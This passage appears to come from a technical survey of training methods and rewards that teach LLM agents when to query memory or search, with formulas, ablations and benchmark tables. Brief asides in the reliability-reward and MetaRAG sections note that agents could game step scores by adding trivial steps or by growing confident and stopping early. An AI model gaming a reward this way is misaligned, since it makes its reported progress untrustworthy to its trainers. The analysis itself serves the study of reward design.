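Each replay is a single attempt, so its result depends partly on luck. Suppose that from some step the agent succeeds 60% of the time with a query and 50% without it. If the two attempts are independent, the agent succeeds only with the query in $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$ of pairs and only without it in $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$. In the other 50%, both attempts succeed or both fail. Comparing results alone would therefore make the query look harmful in 20% of all pairs, or 40% of the pairs in which the results differ, even though it raises the success rate.

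The number of steps then decides the ties. If either attempt is equally likely to be shorter, half the ties also go against the query, and the share of misleading pairs rises from 20% to 45%. The query may well lose more than half, because it uses a step itself. If it wins a share $f$ of the ties, the average process reward is

$$0.5\,\big[(0.3 + 0.5f) - (0.2 + 0.5(1 - f))\big] = 0.5\,(f - 0.4)$$

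This is negative if $f$, the share of ties the query wins, is below 40%, even though the query raises the chance of success by ten points. The task result adds 0.1 in the query's favour on average, so the total, leaving aside the step bonus, is negative only when $f$ is below 20%. ProactAgent could therefore train an agent to avoid some queries that help it succeed but often make it slower.

Running more continuations from the same point reduces the noise. *VinePPO* (2024), a training method tested on mathematics, averages several continuations to estimate how promising a partial solution is. If the example used eight attempts with the query and eight without, the attempts without it would still do better 25% of the time and tie 18% of the time. Excluding ties, they would do better in about 31% of comparisons, compared with 40% for single attempts, but this would take eight times as much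 compute.

ProactAgent instead relies on averaging over many pairs during training. In this example, the average difference in results reaches two standard errors above zero after about 200 pairs from similar situations. A query that nearly always turns failure into success would need far fewer.

### What the gradient argument establishes

Cai and colleagues give a mathematical account of how the pairs teach the agent when to query. Both attempts are identical up to the replayed step. There, one contains the query, to which the policy gives probability $\pi_i$, and the other contains an environment action with probability $\pi_j$. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the advantages of the two attempts, the training update at that step is

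$$\frac{A_i + A_j}{2}\,\nabla \log(\pi_i \pi_j) + \frac{A_i - A_j}{2}\,\nabla \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the model's weights that increases a quantity fastest. The first term raises or lowers the probability of both choices together, while the second shifts the odds between them. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both rewards, so the mean cancels and $A_i - A_j$ is the difference in total reward divided by the group's standard deviation. If the attempt with the query received a higher total reward, training makes the query more probable relative to the action that replaced it. The same update favours the wording of that query, so the agent can learn what to ask for as well as when to ask.

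The argument assumes exact replay and a small update, and it leaves out GRPO's clipping and its penalty for drifting from the reference model. Cai and colleagues also concede that $A_i - A_j$ is not an unbiased estimate of how much the query adds to the expected reward. The difference also includes the process reward and the efficiency terms, and GRPO rescales it by the spread of rewards in each group. Averaging over more pairs would therefore reduce the noise but not remove the bias.

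A larger problem is that ProactAgent adds the process reward to the total for the whole rollout, although the formula describes only the replayed step. GRPO then applies the reward to every action the agent took. If a rollout contains three queries and the replay shows that the second was useful, the first and third also get credit for its +0.5, even if both were unnecessary. This should average out over time as other rollouts test other queries, but attaching the reward only to the tested query would assign credit more precisely.

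*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the comparison to individual steps. Its agents are trained to fix software bugs. After each attempt, the system selects up to four steps at which the model was uncertain, favoring actions that change something, such as editing a file. It restores the program to each of these points, samples a different action and lets the agent finish. The difference in final result between the original attempt and the replay becomes the original action's advantage at that step. The other steps keep the usual group comparison.

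For a step chosen in advance, this difference is an unbiased estimate of how much better the action was than the sampled alternatives, but it can be noisier than the ordinary group comparison. In the example with success rates of 60% and 50%, the difference between two single attempts has a variance of 0.49. Comparing the first attempt with the mean of eight independent attempts that succeed half the time gives a variance of about 0.27. Replays do better when the starting point largely determines the result, because both attempts then tend to succeed or fail together.

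Training with replays took 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for plain GRPO. The agent trained with replays fixed 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 36.4% for plain GRPO. With the same training time and hardware as the replay method, plain GRPO reached only 36.7%. At least for coding agents, replays were a better use of the extra computing than more ordinary rollouts.

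### Results on three benchmarks

ProactAgent's main baseline in the tests is GRPO+Reflexion, which also learns by GRPO. It uses Reflexion to write notes on its past failures for later attempts, but it doesn't learn when to retrieve them. ProactAgent, GRPO+Reflexion and the online version of GRPO all keep learning as they work through the test tasks. All the agents in the table use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agent | ScienceWorld, success | ScienceWorld, rounds | ALFWorld, success | ALFWorld, rounds | StuLife, success | StuGPA |
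|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 33.40 | 27.69% | 32.85 | 2.56% | 6.33 |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 26.51 | 67.69% | 17.84 | – | – |
| GRPO, online | 46.5% | 27.87 | 68.71% | 13.99 | 6.71% | 10.28 |
| GRPO+Reflexion | 55.5% | 27.52 | 67.18% | 16.42 | 9.37% | 13.51 |
| ProactAgent | 73.5% | 18.38 | 71.28% | 12.73 | 12.35% | 19.26 |

The strongest result is on ScienceWorld, where ProactAgent beat GRPO+Reflexion by 18 points, or about 36 of 200 tasks, and needed a third fewer rounds. That lead is too large to attribute to the choice of tasks. The tasks come from *AgentGym-RL* (2025), whose best 7B agent scored 57.0.

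On ALFWorld, ProactAgent leads by only 4.1 points. The success rates fit a test set of 195 tasks, which would make that lead eight tasks and its lead over the online version of GRPO five. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Agents trained without an experience store already do well on ALFWorld, so memory has less room to help. But ProactAgent finished in 12.73 rounds instead of 16.42, which suggests that its queries mainly saved searching.

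ProactAgent achieved a StuGPA of 19.26 on StuLife, slightly higher than the 17.9 that Cai and colleagues recorded for GPT-5 when they introduced the benchmark. ProactAgent had the advantage of updating its weights as it worked, but it still failed about 88% of the tasks.

ProactAgent's gains don't depend on the larger model. With Qwen2.5-3B, it solved 53.5% of the ScienceWorld tasks in 14.35 rounds, while GRPO+Reflexion on the same model solved 29.5% in 20.09. The 3B ProactAgent came within two percentage points of GRPO+Reflexion on the 7B model and took about half as many rounds.

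Cai and colleagues report that the 7B ProactAgent used 430 tokens per ScienceWorld task, compared with 950 for GRPO+Reflexion. That is fewer than 24 tokens per round over 18 rounds, so the figure almost certainly doesn't include everything the model read. The efficiency results cover rounds and tokens but not queries, so they don't show how many needless queries the agent still made.

#### How much the replays contributed

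ProactAgent differs from the methods it was compared with in several ways, so its lead over them doesn't measure the value of the replays. An ablation by Cai and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. They removed the paired reward from training but kept the store, the cold start and GRPO, and they held the agent's weights fixed during testing.

| Version, tested on ScienceWorld | Success | Rounds |
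|---|---|---|
| ProactAgent | 73.5% | 18.38 |
| Weights fixed during testing | 71.5% | 17.15 |
| Weights fixed, trained without the paired reward | 65.0% | 27.31 |

The paired reward added 6.5 points, or about 13 tasks. This gain is plausible but uncertain, since two equally able agents could differ by that much by chance on 200 tasks. Without the paired reward, ProactAgent still scored 13 points higher than GRPO without a memory store. Much of the advantage seems to come from having useful memories and being able to query them, with training on ordinary rewards.

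The effect on rounds is much larger. Without the paired reward, the agent took ten more rounds per task, slightly more than plain GRPO. This is expected, because the margin favours shorter attempts when the results are equal. But Cai and colleagues describe the comparison version as standard GRPO training, so they may also have removed the step bonus and the repetition penalty. If so, some of the saving comes from those simpler terms.

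Another of their numbers overstates the importance of learned retrieval. When they also removed reinforcement learning, success fell from 71.5% to 26.5%, and they attribute the 45-point drop to the loss of proactive retrieval. But reinforcement learning also teaches the agent how to do science experiments. In an agent with no experience store, it raised success from 19.5% after supervised training to 52.0%.

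The store's separate parts made smaller differences. The agent with fixed weights solved 69.0% of ScienceWorld tasks when it had only the store's skills and 67.5% when it had only the facts and episodes. On StuLife, it did better with facts and episodes (11.68%) than with skills (10.74%), perhaps because later tasks there depend on details of earlier ones.

### Decisions that get no comparison

ProactAgent's replays test only queries that the agent made. If the agent opens ten cupboards without consulting its memory, no replay shows what a query at the second cupboard would have done. Replays from other rollouts can help indirectly, because when a replay fails without the query and the original succeeded, the agent becomes more likely to query in similar situations. But if the agent never queries in some kind of situation, it gets no replays there and may keep missing useful queries.

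The remedy is to replay in both directions. CIPO replays the episode with a skill if the agent chose a single tool, and with a single tool if it chose a skill. For question answering with a search engine, Zou and colleagues always force both choices, making one group of rollouts answer without searching and starting the other group with a search already begun. They compare the two groups' average rewards, which is less noisy than comparing two attempts, and shift the advantages towards the better group. SAAS uses similar groups to decide when to penalise a search.

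The system could do the same for an agent with an experience store by inserting the opening tag of a query at any step and letting the policy write the rest. Choosing the step is hard because an episode of 30 steps may contain two or three queries but more than 25 places without one. Choosing steps where the model is uncertain, as in the coding experiments, would narrow the search but miss steps where the agent is confident but wrong.

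ProactAgent also skips the first and last query of each rollout, so it can replay only rollouts with at least three queries. An agent that solves a task with one well-timed query, as in the foil example, gets no process reward for it, while one that makes three queries can earn 0.5 if the middle one helped. Training may therefore favour querying several times, though the step bonus discourages this.

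Cai and colleagues exclude the first and last queries because the start and end of an episode might distort the comparison. Li and colleagues' CIPO experiments give some reason to doubt this choice. Replaying from the first available decision produced a success rate of 36.5%, compared with 34.9% for a decision chosen at random. The difference is small, and the experiments involved tools and skills, not memory, but an early decision affects more of the episode, so the agent may learn more from it.

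The scores also cannot show whether the agent would query on its own at the start of a task, because ProactAgent always retrieves five entries then.

These initial entries may also distort the pairs. Cai and colleagues describe the two attempts as sharing the same history, with only the chosen query blocked. In their list of settings, however, the branch without retrieval also has its starting memory disabled. If so, the replay loses two sources of help, and the margin includes the effects of both, but the query gets all the credit. Suppose the initial entries raise success from 50% to 60% and the later query adds nothing. The pair would then look the same as in the earlier example, and the agent would on average receive more reward for a useless query than for not querying.

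### Where exact replay is possible

The method depends on returning to the same situation. Cai and colleagues assume that the system can restore the environment exactly, that the environment follows the same rules in both attempts, and that the experience store stays fixed and returns the same entries for the same query. They update the store only after the attempts are complete, which meets the last condition. A text simulation of a kitchen can meet the other two by restarting the same room and repeating the agent's moves.

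Restoring the state is harder outside simulations. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) sets a slightly weaker requirement for agents in software sandboxes: a restored snapshot must lead to the same probabilities of what happens next, even if the results differ by chance. Even this requirement rules out many tasks. Before training their coding agents, Li and colleagues ran every task three times and kept only the 3,472 that behaved consistently.

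When an agent works with a browser or desktop programs, repeating its actions may not recreate the same state. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to timing, background activity and replies from remote servers. The researchers' system copies the running workspace, including its memory, files and open programs, so a second attempt can start from the copy. They built it to make training cheaper and faster, but it would also suit comparing attempts with and without a query.

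Restoring a copy of the workspace doesn't undo what the agent did outside it, such as sending an email or placing an order. Developers can train on simulated versions of external services, but an agent that keeps learning from real tasks can't safely repeat those tasks to find out whether a query was needed.

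## Rewarding a query by the change in the model's confidence

Replaying an episode shows how much a query helped, but the system has to restore the environment and let the agent finish the task again. Another method takes less compute because it examines only the step where the agent chose whether to query. The training system has the model write that step's conclusion several times, with and without the reply to the query, and measures the model's confidence in each case. If the reply makes the model much more confident, the system rewards the query. This method generates only a few sentences, and it can score every decision, including a decision not to query.

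### Scoring one step of reasoning

Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, trained agents in this way to answer questions with a Wikipedia search. The agent reasons in steps, with or without a search, and ends each step with a *local conclusion*, a short factual statement that later steps can build on, such as "The film's director was Jane Campion." If the conclusion $y$ has $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and follows the text $c$, its uncertainty is

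$$U(y \mid c) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

This is zero when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it grows as the tokens become less probable.

Sun and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the model's uncertainty into its chance of being right. They took 50,000 search steps, each from a different training question. For each step, the model wrote 32 conclusions without seeing the retrieved passages, and a second model judged how many were right. Accuracy generally fell as average uncertainty rose. They fitted a separate curve for each base model and kept it fixed during training.

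In training, the system deletes the conclusion from each step and has the current policy write new ones. It averages their uncertainty and reads the matching accuracy off the curve. This estimate is the step's reliability, $R$. The two kinds of step then get different scores:

$$S_{\text{proceed}} = R - b \qquad\qquad S_{\text{search}} = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

The reference $b$ is the reliability at the average uncertainty of the 50,000 steps. For a search, both estimates use the same reasoning and query, but only the first includes the passages.

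Suppose $b$ is 0.50 and the agent has to name the director of a famous film. It assigns the name's four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, so the uncertainty is 0.12. If the curve maps this uncertainty to a reliability of 0.75, proceeding without a search receives a reward of $0.75 - 0.50 = +0.25$. A search that raises reliability only to 0.78 would receive a reward of 0.03.

For an obscure film, the uncertainty might be 0.60 and the reliability 0.35. The reward for proceeding would then be −0.15. If a search lowers the uncertainty to 0.12, the reward for searching is $0.75 - 0.35 = +0.40$.

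The total reward is the sum of 0.8 for a correct answer, 0.2 for a valid format, and 0.2 times the average step score. GRPO uses this total as usual.

The step scores only roughly follow the value of a query. If reliability is 0.70 before a search and 0.85 after it, searching scores 0.15 and proceeding scores 0.20, even though the search would make the conclusion right 15 percentage points more often. The answer reward has four times the weight and should usually outweigh this difference, except in groups where every rollout is right. In those groups, GRPO's normalisation magnifies the step scores, just as it magnifies a small penalty.

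Averaging also gives a useful search and a pointless one in the same rollout equal credit, as happens in ProactAgent. And an agent could raise its average by adding steps with obvious conclusions.

### Accuracy and searches

The 7B agent answered 69.3% of questions correctly across seven question sets. The best earlier result was 67.2%, from *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses outside models to check each step. Both figures count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.

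| Questions | Searches, HiPRAG | Searches, reliability reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step (three sets) | 1.51 | 1.19 | −20.9% |
| Multi-step (four sets) | 2.09 | 2.23 | +6.6% |
| All | 1.76 | 1.64 | −6.8% |

The new agent searched less on all three single-step sets and more on all four multi-step ones. It could have learned part of this from the wording of the questions, since multi-step questions are easy to recognise. Individual steps provide better evidence: the new agent searched less often than HiPRAG's when the model was already fairly certain, and both searched often when it was not.

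The lead in accuracy is less certain than the difference in search counts. Sun and colleagues say they reimplemented the rival methods, but their accuracy figures for every rival match those in the HiPRAG paper to the decimal on all seven datasets. The 2.1-point lead therefore probably comes from comparing a new run with older published scores. The two teams also had different baselines. With Qwen2.5-3B, the reliability reward raised accuracy from 61.2% to 65.9%, a gain of 4.7 points over training without it. HiPRAG's reward raised the same model's accuracy from 58.5% to 64.4%, a gain of 5.9 points.

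Both scores helped. The 3B agent reached 63.4% with only the score for proceeding and 62.3% with only the score for searching. When Sun and colleagues replaced the fitted curve with raw confidence, $e^{-U}$, accuracy was 61.9%, so most of the gain depended on the curve. But the replacement also changed the size of the scores, and they kept the same weight on them, so raw confidence might have lost less accuracy with a better-tuned weight.

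A training step took 14.6% longer than with HiPRAG. The finished agent runs without any probes.

### Other tests of the same decision

HiPRAG tests a search for redundancy by giving the search request to the policy as a question on its own, with no passages. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that the new answer means the same as the step's conclusion, the search counts as needless. For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and the logic, and an error counts as a missed search. A rollout with a right answer and valid format earns

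$$1 + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{steps that pass}}{\text{all steps}}$$

Wu and colleagues report that needless searches fell from over 27% of searches in earlier systems to 2.3%. Most of that drop did not come from the new step bonus, since only 5.2% of searches were needless when the same 7B model was trained in the same format without it. Adding the bonus lowered that rate to 2.3%, cut the error rate in steps without a search from 43.3% to 32.6%, and raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%.

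Their ablations with a 3B model suggest that most of the accuracy gain came from training against missed searches, where the agent states something false when it could have searched. Accuracy was 59.3% without any bonus, 58.8% when training only against needless searches, 63.3% when training only against missed searches, and 64.1% when training against both.

The redundancy test uses only one new answer, so a lucky guess can make a search look redundant. If the model gets a fact right 30% of the time without searching, HiPRAG will label a successful search for that fact redundant about 30% of the time. The reliability score should handle this case better because it estimates how often the model would be right.

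β-GRPO, the method in *Search Wisely*, looks at the search request instead of the conclusion. A right answer earns 1 only if every token in the rollout's search requests had a probability above 0.4. Right answers without a search also earn 1. The researchers continued training a 3B Search-R1 model in this way, and it gave exactly the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 30.9% after the same further training with the plain reward. Needless searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, while errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Training from scratch with the threshold failed to teach the model to search well.

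A confident request shows that the model knows how to phrase its search, but not that it knows whether it needs one. An agent can also get high token probabilities by copying. In the paper's example of a successful search, the agent repeated the question almost word for word with a confidence of 0.99.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, ask the model more directly. At each step of training, a separate prompt asks whether it can answer the question confidently, and the system computes

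$$b_t = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$$

A step is consistent if the agent answers when $b_t$ is positive or searches when $b_t$ is negative. The agent receives a reward of 1 plus 0.1 times the share of consistent steps if its final answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. Before choosing each action, the agent also sees a random proposal to search or answer and has to consider whether it is appropriate.

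MetaRAG's 7B agent averaged 45.4% exact answers over seven question sets, compared with 43.9% for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. MetaRAG searched more often, 1.74 times per question against 1.25. Qi and colleagues found that the belief reward reduced the 3B version's searches by a quarter, from 2.14 to 1.60 per question, while accuracy was almost the same with the reward (41.7%) as without it (41.9%). MetaRAG's extra accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from training the agent to examine a proposed action first.

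None of these scores shows whether the agent used what it found. It might search, ignore the passages and give an answer it already knew. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, therefore reward needing the evidence and relying on it together. They train two small classifiers on the model's internal activations. One predicts $k$, the chance that the model would answer correctly without searching. The other predicts $d$, the chance that its answer would change if the passages were deleted from the context. Correct answers earn

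$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1 - k) - \eta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{more than one search}] & \text{with a search} \\ 1 + \alpha\, k & \text{without a search} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are weights. If $d$ is 0.9, the bonus for a search is $0.81\lambda$ when the model had a 10% chance of knowing the answer, but only $0.18\lambda$ when it had an 80% chance.

On Natural Questions, Search-G1's 7B agent answered 51.2% of questions exactly, averaging 1.86 searches per question, compared with 41.7% and 3.09 for Search-R1. The best competing agent reached 49.5%, and Cheng and colleagues could not rule out that it was equally accurate. They also replaced the decisive fact in the passages to test whether the agents would change their answers. Search-G1's agent kept its old answer in 2.8% of cases and Search-R1's in 4.6%.

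The next table compares training with each reward to similar training without it, all on 3B Qwen2.5 models. The teams used different question sets and grading rules, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | What the reward uses | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reward | Certainty of the step's conclusion | 61.2% | 65.9% |
| HiPRAG | Outside checks of each step | 58.5% | 64.4% |
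| β-GRPO | Certainty of the search request | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| MetaRAG | The model's belief that it can answer | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| Search-G1 (compared with Search-R1) | Need for the passages and reliance on them | 23.9% | 31.8% |

### Confident and wrong

A confidence-based score has the same weakness as FLARE's threshold, because a model that is confidently wrong seems not to need a search. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in their own answers was largely unrelated to whether the answers were right. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from a user and as high as 60% when it came from the model, as a local conclusion always does.

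Retrieved text can make a model more confident even when the text is irrelevant or leads it to a wrong answer. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) measured uncertainty in two older 7B models before and after adding documents. On PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects, even a deliberately irrelevant document lowered Mistral's average uncertainty from 1.51 to 0.94 by one measure. When a retrieved document changed Llama 2's answer from right to wrong, its uncertainty by another measure fell from 4.15 to 3.55, when it should have risen. The reliability reward would count both as successful searches.

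The effect is not uniform, since Llama 2 mostly became slightly less certain when an irrelevant document left its answer unchanged. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse when no retrieved passage was helpful but became very good with one helpful passage among ten. Changes in confidence are therefore least reliable when the search fails, which is when the agent most needs to learn that the query was bad.

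There is weak evidence that the first of several searches could mislead an agent. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) gave a model none, some or all of the intermediate facts for 160 three-step questions. Giving it one fact slightly increased its tendency to sound confident when it needed better evidence, while giving it all three nearly eliminated that tendency. The evidence is weak because the increase was small enough to be chance and Lathkar judged confidence from the wording of the answers.

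Sun and colleagues deal with overconfidence mainly through their fitted curve. If conclusions with an uncertainty of 0.12 are right 60% of the time, the curve assigns them 0.60, however certain the model seems. This corrects overconfidence on average but can't distinguish a correct conclusion from a wrong one with the same uncertainty. Sun and colleagues also fit the curve only to steps without the current passages, although half of every search score depends on a step with them. If passages lower uncertainty without improving accuracy, the curve will show an improvement that did not happen.

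In a test on 10,000 search steps from the finished agent, with GPT-5.6 Luna judging the conclusions, larger gains in estimated reliability went with larger gains in judged accuracy. That is good evidence that the score works on average with this search engine, but it doesn't show how often a false conclusion earned a reward.

The agent's own reasoning can also distort the probe, because the system deletes only the conclusion and keeps the reasoning before it. If the agent has already named Jane Campion as the director in that reasoning, the model will probably repeat the name with high confidence, whether or not it is correct. Training could therefore encourage the agent to assert its guesses early.

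The other four methods give their bonus only when the final answer is right, so a confident error usually earns nothing. The reliability reward also applies to wrong answers. Its step scores change the total by at most 0.2 either way, so a wrong answer still can't outscore a right one in the same format. But when every rollout in a group is wrong, training favours the one whose steps looked most reliable.

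Qi and colleagues let wrong answers earn the belief bonus. The 3B agent's accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%, and its searches fell from 1.60 to 1.12, as expected if it learned to become confident and stop searching early. This is evidence against rewarding confidence in failed rollouts, though MetaRAG's score has no fitted curve to limit it. The counterargument is that a failed rollout may contain a good search, and an agent that seldom succeeds learns little if only successes are rewarded.

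HiPRAG and Search-G1 also rely less on confidence. HiPRAG's outside model checks whether a step is true, but this adds model calls and the checker can make errors of its own. Search-G1 trains its first classifier on whether the model answered correctly without searching, so a model that is confidently wrong counts as needing the search.

Such measurements go out of date as the policy changes. By checkpoint 150, Search-G1's original classifiers ranked pairs of questions by need correctly only 48 to 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while refitted classifiers were correct 79 to 80% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore refit them every 25 updates. Without refitting, final accuracy on one multi-step set fell by only about a point, but the agents searched 14 to 15% more. A curve based on token probabilities may go out of date more slowly than a classifier of activations, and the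 one used by Sun and colleagues still tracked accuracy at the end of training.

### Crediting the right answer or the right evidence

If the trainer knows the correct answer, it can measure the model's confidence in that answer alone. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step by how much it raises the probability that the agent gives to the correct answer, so growing confidence in a false answer earns nothing. Agents trained this way on synthetic tasks that involved seeking information over many turns consistently did better than agents trained on outcomes alone, including in customer service and personalisation tasks they had not trained on.

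Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, leave confidence out and reward the evidence itself. They built 14,000 questions with a record of which passages answer each part. If $\phi_t$ is the share of parts that the agent has found evidence for after search $t$, that search earns

$$e_t = \max\left(0,\ \phi_t - \max_{u < t} \phi_u\right)$$

so finding the same passage twice earns nothing. They tried adding this credit to the reward for the whole rollout and, separately, applying it only to the tokens of the search that earned it. With Qwen3-4B, average F1, which gives credit for overlapping words, was 51.3 with outcome rewards, 52.6 with the credit spread over the rollout and 54.3 with the credit on the search. This supports the earlier objection to ProactAgent, and it suggests that the reliability reward might also do better if each score stayed with its own step.

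Evidence credit teaches an agent how to search well more than when to search, because a search gets the same reward whether or not the model already knows the fact. Using evidence credit with an experience store would also require a record of which entries help with which task, which nobody has in advance.

### What a local conclusion would be in a kitchen

The results for the reliability reward, HiPRAG, β-GRPO, MetaRAG and Search-G1 all come from question answering, where a step ends in a statement that is true or false. A step in ALFWorld ends in an action such as "open cabinet 3", which has a low probability whenever several cabinets look equally promising. FLARE's threshold would have the same problem there.

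The conclusion would have to be a belief about the world that the environment can confirm or refute, such as "the apple is in the bin". Suppose six closed containers seem equally likely to hold the apple, and memory returns a note that the bin held it in 40% of earlier kitchens. The chance that the agent's best guess is right rises from 0.17 to 0.40, so the reward for the query is 0.23. When memory returns advice about a procedure, the belief could be a prediction, such as "the bulb will light if this foil completes the circuit".

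The curve would need to be refitted on such beliefs. A simulator can supply the labels because it tracks where the apple is, but outside a simulator the agent has to wait for an observation to get a label. The probe only generates text, so it would still work with a live website or a desktop program, where exact replay is often impossible.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* that checking an agent's beliefs can be used to train it in interactive tasks. Before each action, their agent marks which statements from a fixed list it believes. It earns a reward for the share of checkable beliefs that the next observation supports. If the evidence comes later, the credit goes back to the step where the agent formed the belief. A Qwen2.5-1.5B agent trained this way completed 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 75.1% of WebShop tasks, 7.1 and 7.7 percentage points more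 than the best rival method that also scored individual steps. The agent had no memory to query, so the experiment did not test whether checking beliefs can be used to reward queries.

A belief score would also miss replies that matter only later. For example, a note at step 3 that things can only be washed in the sink may not change the agent's belief about where the apple is, but may save it several steps after it finds the apple. Replaying the whole episode would capture that benefit.

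## Leaving the decision to a separate component

The rewards described so far train the acting model to decide when to query memory. The alternative is to leave that model unchanged and have a separate component decide when to use memory. This component can be a small module attached to the model, a second language model, a fixed rule or a lookup table. Most of the evidence comes from interactive tasks such as doing household chores, using websites and command lines, and handling customer service.

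### A trigger attached to a frozen model

*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) adds two small sets of trainable weights to a frozen language model. One set, the trigger, decides when to bring in memory. The other, the weaver, produces the memory as a short run of vectors that the model reads like tokens but that don't correspond to words. The weaver's weights hold what the system learns from earlier tasks, so the basic version has no external memory. Another version adds an experience store, using the text the model has written so far as the query, and the weaver condenses what the store returns.

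The trigger acts only when the model has just written a delimiter, such as a comma or a full stop. It reads the model's internal activations and outputs a probability, and the system then draws "invoke" or "skip" at random with that probability. Zhang and colleagues trained the weaver first, then fixed it and trained the trigger by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$R(\tau) - \lambda \sum_j \max(0,\ d_j - \bar{p})$$

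Here $R(\tau)$ is the task reward, and $d_j$ is 1 if the trigger invokes memory at point $j$ and 0 if it skips. The term $\bar{p}$ is the average invocation rate among rollouts that scored at or above the median.

Because $d_j$ is either 0 or 1, the formula amounts to a penalty of $\lambda(1 - \bar{p})$ per invocation. The penalty is $0.2\lambda$ if the better rollouts invoke memory 80% of the time, and $0.8\lambda$ if they invoke it 20% of the time. It is the same for useful and needless invocations, as is a penalty on the number of queries. The penalty could also reinforce itself, since it grows as the trigger invokes memory less often.

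On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B completed 90.6% of tasks with MemGen, compared with 85.6% when GRPO trained the model's own weights. SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, completed 63.6% with MemGen and 55.4% with GRPO. These results reflect the combined effect of the trigger and the weaver. To test the trigger alone, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept the weaver, and changed when memory was added.

| When memory enters | GPQA (science) | KodCode (programming) | TriviaQA |
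|---|---|---|---|
| At random, probability 0.2 | 15.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| At random, probability 0.5 | 16.7% | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| At random, probability 0.8 | 12.6% | 53.6% | 62.2% |
| At every delimiter | 17.3% | 56.2% | 64.2% |
| When the trigger chooses | 18.3% | 58.2% | 65.0% |

The trigger gained only one or two points over invoking memory at every delimiter. The TriviaQA scores for random timing fall by six points and then rise by five as the probability increases, which suggests differences of one or two points could be noise. None of the three tests is an interactive task like ALFWorld.

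A trigger trained on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K invoked memory most often on that dataset, less often on GPQA and least often on KodCode. MemGen's gains followed the same order, at 19.6, 6.1 and 3.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trigger can detect when memory will help. The comparison covers only three datasets, so the trigger may instead have learned to recognise text that resembles its training data.

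### A second model that reminds or stays silent

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the decision to a complete second language model. They want to stop agents from acting as if they had never seen a fact that appeared early in a long task. In one of their examples, an airline customer claimed Gold status, although the records showed a regular member. The agent paid compensation based on the claim, but relied on the records when the second model reminded it to.

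This second model, the memory agent, runs before every action. It reads the task, the last eight messages and its own notes on facts, failed attempts and progress. It updates the notes, then either writes a short reminder for the next action or writes nothing. The notes cover only the current task, so the experiments test when to bring memory in, but not whether experience from earlier tasks helps.

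Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent in the main tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench consists of conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

| Acting model | Benchmark | Alone | With the memory agent | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 of 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 of 85 |
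| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 of 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 of 278 |

Sonnet gained more than Opus did, but Sonnet was monitored by Opus, a stronger model. On τ²-Bench, Opus alone solved more tasks than Sonnet did with Opus monitoring it, so an operator who can afford to run Opus at every step might do better to use it as the agent. When a second copy of Opus monitored Opus, the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

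Letting the memory agent choose when to speak made almost no difference to success. In tests on τ²-Bench, with Sonnet acting and Opus as the memory agent, a version that had to give a reminder at every step reached 61.5%. The selective version reached 61.2% or 61.8%, because the paper reports two different scores for it on the shop tasks. Either score differs from 61.5% by one task out of 278. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that weights the three domains equally, which puts the selective version ahead by 64.3% to 63.5%, but that lead depends on three airline tasks. A version that kept no notes and commented only on recent messages still reached 60.8%, so most of Sonnet's gain seems to come from having Opus comment at all.

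Because calling Opus at every step is expensive, Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent for a larger, frozen Qwen model. They first trained the smaller model to imitate recorded sessions of a prompted memory agent. They then trained it with GRPO, focusing on the turns identified from earlier rollouts as likely to affect the result. The table shows results on held-out command-line tasks from the same collection as the training tasks.

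| Memory agent | Average reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 56 |
| Untrained | 0.693 | 54 |
| After supervised training | 0.720 | 58 |
| After supervised training and GRPO | 0.734 | 58 |

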